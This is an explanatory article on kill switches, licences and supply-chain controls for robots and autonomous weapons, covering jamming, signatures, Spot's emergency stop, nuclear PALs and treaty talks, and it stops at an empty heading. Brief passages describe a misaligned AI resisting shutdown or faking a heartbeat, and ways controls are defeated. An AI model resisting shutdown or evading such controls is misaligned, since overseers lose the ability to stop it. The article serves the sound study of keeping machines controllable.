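# Remote-disable mechanisms and supply-chain controls for robots and autonomous weapons

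## What it means to be able to switch off a robot or a weapon

Remote disable means stopping a machine, or one of its functions, by a signal from elsewhere. It is one of several ways to keep robots and autonomous weapons stoppable after they leave the factory. A maker can build in a command that halts the machine. It can also make the machine depend on a cryptographic permission, which may expire after a fixed time. A government can impose supply-chain controls, such as legal restrictions on who may buy, sell or import the motors, batteries and chips that these machines need. People commonly call nearly all of these methods "kill switches", although the methods fail in quite different ways.

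Armed forces want these machines in large numbers. By one estimate, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. It is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

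Suppose an army keeps two hundred armed quadcopters at a base. Software on each drone picks out vehicles that approach the perimeter, and one operator supervises them all. The drones leave their patrol area and begin to follow the army's own trucks. The cause could be a bad map file, an intruder on the network, an officer who has changed sides, or the targeting software itself. These causes look much the same from the ground for the first few minutes. The operator needs to know which disable mechanisms can still reach the drones, and which part of the drone each one would act on.

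### The parts a control can act on

The drone's radio receives a message from the ground and passes it to the flight controller, a small computer that keeps the aircraft level and turns an instruction such as "fly to this point" into a speed for each motor. Many drones carry a second processor, the companion computer, for heavier work such as recognising objects in video. Motor drivers, the circuits between the battery and the motors, switch the current so that each rotor turns at the speed set by the flight controller. Weapon release usually has its own circuit, which operates a latch or sends a firing pulse. A walking robot has much the same layout but more motors. Each joint has an actuator, which is a motor with its gearing and electronics.

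A disable control can act on the radio, the processor, the motor drivers, the battery or the weapon release. The radio is the cheapest place to put one, but the control fails if someone jams the frequency or cuts off the antenna. A check in the processor's software is also inexpensive, but anyone who can rewrite the software can remove it. A cut-off at the motor drivers works even when the processor is running bad code, provided the cut-off signal doesn't pass through that processor. If the drones are quadcopters that fly for thirty minutes on a charge, whoever controls the chargers can ground them within half an hour. A lock on the weapon release still lets a drone fly home, but it also lets it ram something.

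Stopping also has to leave the machine in a safe state, such as sitting down, landing or holding fire. For PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists flying home, landing, and "disarm", which stops the motors at once and makes a hovering quadcopter fall. If simultaneous faults call for different responses, the autopilot takes the most severe one. Its most drastic option, flight termination, shuts off all the controllers and sets the outputs to preset values that can release a parachute. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, the order can come from an onboard safety check, a ground station or the companion computer. In the example, if the fault lay in targeting software on the companion computer and the radio connected directly to the flight controller, the operator's order would bypass the faulty software.

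Shutdown is harder for systems that are spread over many machines or are in the middle of something dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, gives the example of driving, where another system has to take over the car when the main one shuts down.

### Robots, remotely piloted weapons and autonomous weapons

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under computer control, and many robots carry no weapon. With a remotely piloted weapon, a person at a distance chooses the target and decides to fire, even if software does most of the flying. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*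 (2023) quotes the full definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The two hundred quadcopters are therefore autonomous weapons whether or not someone supervises them.

A change of software can move the same airframe from one category to another. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) accounts for this by requiring senior approval for an autonomous version of an existing non-autonomous weapon, before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attacks by striking equipment rather than people, so the example fleet might well qualify. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a humanoid robot that carries crates in an army depot.

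The Department of Defense directive requires the weapons it covers to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. AI capabilities must include the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". These provisions specify what a commander must be able to do but leave the mechanism to the designers. They may be out of date, since in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

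The ability to switch off a weapon matters more when a person only monitors it than when a person must approve each strike. A weapon that needs approval will not strike if the person does nothing. Under monitoring, the strike goes ahead unless the person interrupts it, so the ability to interrupt is the only human control. US targeting doctrine may be moving toward monitoring. Revised principles of April 2026 envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

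### Four kinds of control

The difference between approving and monitoring also applies to the mechanisms for disabling a machine. There are four, and they differ most when communications fail. A stop command halts a machine that otherwise keeps running. An authorization to operate is a signal or code without which the machine will not run. An expiring licence is an authorization valid for a fixed period, after which the machine stops unless someone renews it. Supply-chain controls deny parts for machines that have yet to be built or repaired.

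| Control | What the machine does without contact | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Runs on | Jamming shields a rogue machine from its owner |
| Authorization to operate | Stops, or never starts | Jamming can ground the owner's own fleet if permission must arrive by radio |
| Expiring licence | Runs until the licence ends, then stops | The owner must wait out the remaining term |
| Denial of parts | Runs until something wears out | Machines already in service are unaffected for months or years |

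Authorization can come from a code entered before use instead of a radio signal. US nuclear weapons, for example, have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming until the correct code is entered. A drone could likewise require a code at take-off, but that code would give no control over the drone once it was in the air.

The length of a licence's term determines both how long a rogue drone can keep running and how long a loyal one can withstand jamming. Suppose each quadcopter renews its licence continuously while it has contact, and each renewal lasts for a time *T*. A drone can then run for another *T* after contact is jammed or the owner stops renewing, so the owner cannot shorten one period without shortening the other. If *T* is 24 hours, a rogue drone has time for up to 48 half-hour flights, provided somebody keeps changing its batteries. If *T* is ten minutes, the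 danger from a rogue drone ends quickly, but eleven minutes of jamming disables the base's defence.

The distinction between a stop command and an authorization is less clear in real autopilots, because designers have to choose what happens when the link drops. *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, from the manual for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes a typical choice: the aircraft circles for perhaps a minute and then flies a preset route home. Losing the link changes what the aircraft does but doesn't switch it off. If a designer instead makes the drone land whenever the link drops, the link acts as an authorization that expires after a few seconds without contact. But this choice is easy to reverse. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, from the manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, explains how to disable the response to a lost control link in particular automatic modes,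 and an army that expects jamming has an obvious reason to do so.

Authorization can also be built deeper into the hardware. Song and colleagues describe chips that would block or halt a computing job that fails an authentication check. They consider engineering these mechanisms the main obstacle to using them.

### Keys and signatures

If anyone could send a valid stop command, the enemy could disable the army's quadcopters. The army therefore signs each command using a secret key, a long random number that only it has. A digital signature is a proof, computed from the message and the secret key, that the message came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered it. Each drone checks the signature with a second number, the public key, which is of no practical help in forging one. The drones store only the public key, so an enemy who captures one and reads its memory can check the army's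 orders but cannot forge them. If every drone instead stored the same secret key, the capture of one would expose all two hundred.

An enemy who records a signed landing order on Monday can replay it to the drone on Tuesday, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the drone generates a fresh random number and sends it to the control station, which signs the order and the number together. The drone acts only if the number is the one it has just sent. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so chance repeats are not a practical concern. The exchange needs a working link in both directions. Where the station can only broadcast, designers use a counter or the time of day instead. Expiring licences also depend on time, so anyone who can set back a drone's clock can make an expired licence valid again.

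Threshold signing removes the dependence on one key holder by requiring any *k* of *n* holders to agree before a valid signature exists. If three of five must agree, a thief who steals two holders' shares of the key cannot sign anything, and the army can lose touch with two holders and still give orders. In general, it takes *k* holders to issue an order and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. The drones keep flying if holders block a stop command, but come down if holders block a licence renewal.

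None of this helps a message get through jamming, and a signature doesn't show that the right person holds the key. A processor running altered software can also skip the signature check.

### The update channel

Many robots and drones receive software updates from their maker over a network, and well-designed ones install only updates that carry the maker's signature. The maker can use an update to disable a machine remotely, even if nobody thinks of updates as a form of control. For example, an update can set the maximum motor speed to zero, block take-off or shrink the area in which a drone will fly. Makers offer this channel openly as a service, unlike a backdoor, which is a hidden means of access.

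The ability to update a machine's software also gives power over its other controls. An update can replace the code that checks stop commands, or the public key that the code uses. Even if the army holds the key to the stop command, a maker that holds the key to the updates can override the army's control.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US personnel depend on. The memorandum lists contract clauses as one means. A clause can make sending a disabling update a breach of contract, but the maker can still disable the machine as long as it accepts any update the maker signs. A technical remedy would be to require the owner's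 signature on every update as well as the maker's, but the owner would then have to inspect each update and wait longer for security fixes.

### Five adversaries

The control that would have saved the trucks depends on what turned the drones against them. FAS's *weapons autonomy*, a Federation of American Scientists notice about the directive's first version in 2012, quotes the US military's long-standing list of possible causes: human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyber attack and infiltration of industry. For choosing a control, these can be grouped into three threats, namely malfunction, an enemy and a hostile supplier. To these we can add a usurper inside the state and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

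A plain stop command can usually deal with a malfunction if the radio still works, because no one is trying to defeat it. But if the command is simple enough for any bystander to use in an accident, an enemy can use it too.

A thief or an army that captures the machine can defeat a stop command by removing the antenna. Requiring an authorization or a licence still works, because whoever took the machine has to obtain something they lack, but it does not protect against the supplier that built the lock.

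A hostile supplier may have designed the chip that checks the signatures, or may hold the update key. Excluding that supplier's products addresses this danger but does not stop a country's own officials from misusing machines made at home.

The usurper is a general, a minister or a head of state who already holds valid keys. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers military robots that obey one such person. Because his signatures are valid, the authentication that keeps out thieves works in his favour. Threshold signing, which requires several keyholders to approve a command, can deny him sole control, but it also slows the response to an ordinary malfunction, when a delay of seconds matters.

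A misaligned AI may be running on the processor that a stop command is meant to halt. Song and colleagues list systems that act to prevent humans from shutting them down as one of the difficulties for off-switches. Five honest key holders cannot make such a system check the orders they sign, though they can keep it from forging one.

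## Stopping a machine on command

A designer has to decide in advance what a machine will do when it receives a stop command, and cutting the power is often a poor choice. A wheeled cart that loses power on level ground rolls to a halt. A walking robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls over without power. A quadcopter that loses power at a height of 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance.

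In one wheeled robot made by Husarion, the built-in computer continually sends a signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate unit. If the heartbeat ends, that unit immediately stops the motor drivers and latches the emergency stop, so the robot stays still even if the heartbeat returns. This is safer than relying on the computer to send a "stop" message, because a crashed computer can't send anything. But a heartbeat only shows that the program sending it is still running. Other software on the same computer could be driving the robot into a wall, and a misaligned AI could keep the heartbeat going on purpose.

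A walking robot needs a gentler procedure. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the developer documentation for the four-legged robot Spot, abruptly cutting motor power makes the robot drop, so developers should have it settle first where possible. But sitting down takes time and requires working motors and balance software. If a fault in that software is the reason for the stop, the operator may have to cut the power anyway and let the robot fall.

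### The humanoid that fell in Beijing

In August 2026 a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while staff tried to restrain it. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, and the engineers appeared to struggle to power it down, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), which drew on a social media video. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relies on a Chinese portal's story about a visitor's footage. It describes the same failed attempts to calm the robot but doesn't mention a lost connection, so the cause is less well supported than the fall and the struggle.

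If the connection did fail, a stop command sent over it could not have reached the robot. A timer inside the robot that cut motor power after a few seconds without contact would have ended the thrashing. Cutting power would have been fairly harmless by then because the robot was already on the floor, but moments earlier, while it was upright, it would have fallen. A good stop procedure for a humanoid must therefore account for its posture.

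Technology columnist Mala Bhargava (Mint, 2026) says that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off. She wants home robots to have a hardware emergency stop that cuts power to movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi or the robot's compliance. Such a switch would still work if the connection were lost, but somebody has to reach it, which is hard when a heavy robot is flailing on the floor and impossible when a drone is in the air.

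### Spot's emergency stop

Spot can stop on its own when it loses a connection. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the procedure. A developer first gives the robot a configuration that lists the programs, called endpoints, that must check in with it and how long each may go without doing so. An endpoint might run on the operator's tablet. Each endpoint then registers with the robot and begins to check in. Spot allows power to its motors only if every endpoint has registered, has checked in without requesting a stop, and is within its time limit.

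To stop Spot deliberately, an endpoint sends one of two orders. "Cut" removes power from the actuators at once, while "settle then cut" makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. Any one endpoint can stop the robot, but all of them must keep checking in for it to run. Each extra endpoint therefore lets another person stop Spot, and adds another connection whose failure will stop it.

During each check-in, the robot sends a number, called a challenge, and the endpoint has to return it with every binary digit flipped, so that 1010 becomes 0101. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. A correct answer shows that a live program, not a recording of an old check-in, has received the robot's latest message. It doesn't show who is running that program, because flipping digits requires no secret key, so other parts of the system have to keep impostors out.

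This emergency stop is largely an authorization to operate, because the robot loses motor power when the check-ins stop. The time limit determines how far the robot can travel after the last check-in. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres a second, a ten-second limit allows up to 15 metres. Developers can set a much longer limit, up to 65,530 seconds (a little over 18 hours) even for the endpoint whose messages the robot's firmware verifies.

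Up to software release 3.2, Spot's motors would not run unless a developer had set up this service. Since release 3.3 it has been optional, and developers can instead write a policy that sets what the robot does as time without contact increases. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, begins an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60.

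However, a developer can remove any policy, and Spot can operate without one. A policy can also disappear when a new operator takes over. If the developer has tied it to the first operator's lease, the token that gives a program control of the robot, Spot deletes the policy when it issues the next lease. These policies can protect people if a connection breaks or a program freezes, but they do little against someone who controls the software and wants the robot to keep moving.

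### Flight termination on US test ranges

A missile cannot stop safely in mid-flight, and an aircraft with failed controls may be unable to land. On US test ranges, the safest option is often to crash such a vehicle in an area without people. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), also known as RCC 319, is the ranges' shared standard for the equipment that does this. A termination system must disable the vehicle's propulsion and keep the debris away from protected areas even in the worst wind. For an aircraft, forcing the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding may be preferable to using explosives. Once termination begins, it must be irrevocable.

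Range safety staff normally control the termination equipment, so the decision to use it isn't left to the team testing the vehicle, who stand to lose an expensive prototype.

The safety officer's console sends an arm command by radio to ready the system and a terminate command to end the flight. The receiver must reject a terminate command unless a valid arm command came before it. The receiver's output then goes directly to the arming devices, so a fault in the flight computer need not block it. Requiring two commands in order makes it unlikely that a stray signal will destroy the vehicle, but it offers less protection against an intruder. Some receivers recognise each command as a combination of tones, and anyone who knows the tones and has a suitable transmitter could send both. Digital messages are easier to secure because they can carry a code computed from a secret key.

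RCC 319 requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Suppose engineers tried to demonstrate this by trials alone and saw no failures. They would need enough trials, *n*, that a system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 trials.

Destroying three thousand missiles to test a receiver is impractical, so the ranges instead accept strict design rules, tests of every component and checks of the whole system before flight. With few exceptions, such as the antenna, no single failure may prevent termination. Engineers therefore install two sets of equipment with separate batteries, cables and connectors, and mount them as far apart as they can so that damage to one set spares the other.

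Even a stop mechanism with a reliability of 0.999 may not stop a whole fleet. If each of the army's two hundred quadcopters had one, and failures were independent, the chance that all of them would stop would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. At a reliability of 0.99, it would be 13%. Independence is also a generous assumption, because a software bug common to all the drones could disable every stop mechanism at once.

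The ranges can also use a fail-safe on the vehicle that automatically sends the arm and terminate signals if the command signal disappears, or the battery voltage drops, for longer than a set time. Engineers can connect two receivers so that neither fail-safe acts until both have detected a problem, which prevents one faulty receiver from destroying the vehicle. The team testing the vehicle must accept the remaining risk of losing it by mistake. That risk is reasonable on a test range, where the area below is clear and nobody is trying to interfere, but in combat the same fail-safe would let an enemy destroy aircraft by jamming the command signal.

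An autonomous flight termination system does not need a radio link. Its onboard computer tracks the vehicle and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks preset limits. RCC 319 requires at least two independent sources of tracking data and allows interruptions of no more than three seconds. A range may let this system replace radio commands only with specific approval for the mission and the vehicle. On the quadcopters, a similar device could bring down any drone that left its patrol area, even if the operator had lost contact. But it would need accurate position data, and jamming can block satellite navigation too. If a bad map file had sent the drones after the trucks, a termination computer that used the same file would not have detected the error.

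### Jamming and the loss of recall

A jammer drowns out a command by transmitting noise on the receiver's frequency. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre from it, the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the command. RCC 319 requires the command signal to exceed the receiver's minimum by 12 decibels, a factor of about 16, in almost every direction around the vehicle. That margin allows for an awkward antenna angle, but it wouldn't overcome a jammer at close range. Directional antennas and signals spread over many frequencies can reduce the jammer's advantage.

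Patchy jamming may only delay a stop command. If the operator repeats the command every second and the jammer blocks 90% of the copies at random, the chance that none gets through in 30 seconds is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the jammer blocks 99%, the chance rises to 74%. A stop within 30 seconds may be soon enough for a drone on patrol, but not for one already diving at a target.

Armies can respond to jamming by building drones that need less contact with their operators. A drone that recognises its target with its own camera can finish an attack after the link drops. Jamming then no longer protects the target, but the operator also cannot call off the attack.

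On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killed three civilians. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, citing the New York Times, write in Asia Times that the Russians had programmed the drone to fly to the station. As it approached, an AI system chose the precise target, probably propane tanks that it recognised. Schwarz and Dorsey do not report whether the drone still had a link or whether its crew could have recalled it. Even with a perfect link, a crew could overrule the AI's choice only between that choice and the impact. If a drone picks its target from 500 metres away and flies at 50 metres a second, the crew has ten seconds.

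Operators can still recall a drone despite radio noise if it trails a fibre-optic cable, which the noise doesn't affect. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Any drone, with or without a cable, also needs a rule for what to do if it loses contact.

| Response to a lost link | Main danger | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone may get lost if jamming also blocks navigation, or bring a faulty weapon back to its own side | The mission ends, and the drone may lead the enemy to its base |
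| Land | The drone may come down among civilians or on enemy ground | The mission ends, and the enemy may capture the drone |
| Continue | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack | Little |
| Self-destruct | Debris and explosives fall on whatever is below | The drone is gone, for the cost of a transmission |

Armies that expect jamming will tend to favour "continue", but the choice need not apply to everything the drone does. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in a Modern War Institute commentary that a weapon should immediately lose any permission that depended on the missing information, but may keep others. For instance, it might have to hold fire but still be allowed to navigate, follow a target or return to a designated area.

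Oktenli's main concern is that software may restore full permission to attack as soon as the link returns for a moment or a single clean position reading arrives. An enemy who jams in pulses can then influence when the weapon is able to fire. Oktenli would restore permission only after good evidence has persisted for a time, after independent confirmation, or after new input from an operator. If the target track or the software version changed in the meantime, the earlier permission would no longer count.

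Oktenli also considers the objection that an enemy who knows jamming restricts a weapon will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He answers that giving a weapon full permission doesn't overcome the jamming if its information is bad, and that some kinds of target could stay open to attack if several onboard sensors agree. This is more persuasive for a weapon hunting near civilians than for the quadcopters defending a base, where holding fire might get the defenders killed. Oktenli accepts that the two cases need different rules. He offers no test results, so it remains unclear how long a weapon should have to wait before it regains permission, or how much that wait would protect an enemy.

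### What existing rules require

Jamming may prevent a weapon that cannot keep within its commander's limits from getting further operator input. To comply with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the weapon must then be able to break off by itself. In a Modern War Institute commentary, Oktenli notes that the directive also requires tests against adaptive adversaries with realistic countermeasures, and that a newer Pentagon manual directs testers to include electronic attack. He finds no explicit requirement to track how a weapon's permissions change during such a test. Without that record, testers could miss a weapon that regains permission to fire too early.

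Other states have accepted similar language in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under this nonbinding declaration, states should have safeguards against failures of military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, contains a binding but more general duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. But the protocol has no explicit rule on how long an attacker must remain able to do so, which leaves room to argue that a weapon that cannot be recalled is lawful if the attack was lawful at launch.

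Standards for civilian machines are more specific about how a machine should stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines a category 0 stop as the immediate removal of power and a category 1 stop as a controlled halt followed by the removal of power. ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, permits either. Spot's "cut" and "settle then cut" resemble these two categories, although Spot's service runs in software and a developer can leave it out. Unlike a factory arm on a fixed base, a humanoid will usually fall over if it loses power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

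No treaty yet specifically requires states to be able to deactivate autonomous weapons. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). One of its drafts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included a measure to ensure that people can switch these weapons off in good time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

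The "and/or" weakens the measure considerably. A weapon that destroyed itself after two hours, or went inert as some landmines do, would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon before then. Other measures in the draft would limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. They would also bar the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A commander can set all these limits before launch, and they don't need a working link afterwards.

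The 128 states party to the convention agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Negotiators had first weakened it. Changes sought by states including Russia and the United States removed references to design and development, and to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The loss of "design and development" matters for stop mechanisms because engineers have to provide them before an army fields the weapon. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation measure among the deletions, but it may still have been removed. Turkey said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

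In November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement that most countries supported. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on the previous month's resolution, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states adopt one, any specific duty to be able to switch off an autonomous weapon rests on national rules such as the Pentagon's directive.

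## Machines that run only with permission

If a weapon needs authorization to operate, its owner can stop a thief from using it without having to find the weapon or reach it by radio. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on US nuclear weapons. Later proposals for locking tanks, drones and AI chips borrow a good deal from the PAL, although a nuclear warhead has little in common with a cheap drone.

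### The coded lock on nuclear weapons

In the 1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe because it could not keep enough troops there to stop a Soviet invasion. Many were in allied countries it did not fully trust. Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) gives this distrust as the original reason for locking the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in NATO. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had argued that they would also protect against "individual psychotics" and deter troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis.

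The generals feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable, and they resented the suggestion that they needed restraining. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin attributes much of their resistance to distrust of Kennedy, whom they thought too young and too liberal. They accepted the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front, where Soviet troops might capture one but would not be able to use it. Although meant as a restraint, the locks therefore let the army spread its weapons more widely.

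The first PALs were five-digit mechanical combination locks, according to *nsam 160*, Bellovin's web page about the memorandum. Newer ones take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong entries. Bellovin doesn't say how many tries are allowed, but if the limit were ten, a thief guessing a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the weapon.

The lock's position matters as much as its code, because a lock on the outside of the casing would only delay someone with tools. The permissive action link (PAL) therefore has to block a path inside the weapon that every detonation must use. Bellovin worked from unclassified documents and is partly guessing, but he thinks the PAL controls switches on the high-voltage supply to the detonators, behind a tamper-resistant skin. One weapons designer said that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as taking out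 a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Bellovin also infers that the lock doesn't contain the secret needed to arm the weapon, so a thief couldn't learn it by taking the weapon apart.

Nuclear weapons have another device that looks similar but only prevents accidents. It blocks the electrical path unless it receives a specific pattern of 24 binary digits, and it locks up after a single wrong digit. The pattern isn't secret, because the designers only needed one that a fire or a crash would be extremely unlikely to produce. The digit-flipping reply in Spot's emergency stop also protects against accidents in this way.

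### Always and never

Leaders want a nuclear weapon that will always work when they properly order its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called the conflict between these goals the always/never dilemma. Almost anything that strengthens "never" adds a way for the weapon to fail when it is needed, such as a lost code, a stuck switch or the death of the only officer who knew the combination. Keeping the codes next to the weapon makes it more likely to work when ordered, but also makes it easier for attackers who seize the site to use it.

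A well-known story shows how far people may go to make sure a weapon always works when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the launch code for its US-based missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force later denied it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with "use control systems", which are separate locks on launching a missile. But Bellovin repeats the claim about the zeros in his own history. If the claim is true, the locks worked but protected nothing, because the people they were meant to restrain had chosen the code.

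False refusals also become more likely the more often people use a machine. If a lock wrongly blocks one legitimate use in a thousand, a drone has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once in 500 attempted flights (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), while a warhead that is never fired may never be wrongly blocked outside a test.

### Why drones are harder to lock

Soldiers need to pick up whichever drone has a full battery, so an army would be tempted to give all its drones the same code. This undermines the limit on wrong entries. An enemy who had captured 10,000 drones could try ten different codes on each, ruining nearly all of them. Those 100,000 guesses would have a 10% chance of finding a six-digit code, which would then open every drone captured afterwards. A longer code prevents guessing, but a prisoner could still reveal it, because thousands of soldiers would know it.

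The limit on tries is also too drastic for machines in constant use. Permanently disabling a stolen warhead is a good outcome, and an army can tolerate occasionally losing one to a technician's mistake. But if drones permanently disabled themselves after a few wrong entries, a saboteur could ruin a shelf of them in an afternoon, so a drone's lock has to let the rightful owner back in after failed attempts.

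The hardest feature of a nuclear weapon's permissive action link (PAL) to copy in a drone is its position in the firing system. Rebuilding that system around the PAL would take rare expertise. A quadcopter can't fly unless every motor turns, so a lock could also sit where every use depends on it, but the parts there are ordinary and anyone can buy them. Warheads also stay under guard, whereas attack drones routinely crash on the enemy's side of the line.

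Finally, the stakes are lower for drones. A government will accept a slightly less reliable warhead to prevent one unauthorized nuclear explosion, but few soldiers would accept a less reliable drone to prevent the enemy from reusing a captured one, since the enemy already has plenty of drones.

### Mines that expire

A timer that nobody can renew is the simplest way to limit how long a weapon can work, and some landmines already have one. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to have a self-destruct mechanism. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, called self-deactivation, which makes it inert when a part it needs, such as the battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still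 function after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, these limits allow up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after a month and up to 10 to remain live after four months. To cut the number from 1,000 to 10, the backup has to work in 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct. That is plausible because a mine that needs electricity to fire cannot fire with a flat battery, whatever else has gone wrong. The limits apply to how mines are designed and built, though, and mines in mud and frost may not meet them. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa convention, whether or not the mines destroy themselves.

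A mine's timer needs no link, code or keyholder, but the owner can't extend it if the front line hasn't moved. A fixed timer suits a mine, which an army lays once and never expects to use again. A flat battery doesn't disable a drone for long, because crews recharge drone batteries many times a day. A designer could power the weapon's firing circuit from a separate, non-rechargeable battery, but crews would then have to replace it in every drone they kept, and a captor could replace it too.

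### Weapons renewed by satellite

In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of US-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed giving such weapons an expiry date. After that date, a tank or missile would work only if it received a coded "renew" signal from one of several satellites. The satellites would send renewals routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon.

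Zittrain preferred expiry to a stop command because an enemy who learned to forge a stop command could disable a tank in the middle of a battle, while one who forged a renewal could only keep a weapon running past its date, as he explained in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*. He is right about forgery, but an enemy can also block renewals without breaking any code.

Zittrain acknowledged several problems. Tanks start without a key because keys are easy to lose on a battlefield. Many security experts consider it "game over" once an attacker physically has a device, so he would judge a lock by how much time and effort it takes to break. He also worried that governments would hand out more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later. History supports this worry, since the generals accepted the PAL as a way to move nuclear weapons forward.

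Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog were much harsher in their comments on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014). Most gave no credentials and none had tested anything, but some of their objections are good. A missile may lie in a bunker for twenty years with its electronics off, so nothing would run the clock. If the missile relies on GPS instead, a cheap jammer defeats it. Someone with hand tools could replace the firing circuit of most conventional weapons. One reader thought such a lock would work only once, as a surprise, and the enemy would then strip it out of everything they captured.

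Another reader suggested something closer to a PAL. The army would keep its heavy weapons locked in the depot and unlock them just before a mission, using codes held by commanders. If the enemy overran the depot, the defenders would only have to destroy the codes, and the enemy could use only the weapons that were already unlocked. This scheme needs no satellite or clock, and it looks better than Zittrain's version for expensive equipment that spends most of its time in storage.

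Satellite renewal also requires a way to exclude captured weapons. If every tank accepted the same broadcast, captured tanks would be renewed too. The satellites would therefore have to send a different code for each weapon or small batch, and the army would have to know which weapons it had lost. After a rout like the one at Mosul, compiling a list of them might take days.

### Licences for AI chips

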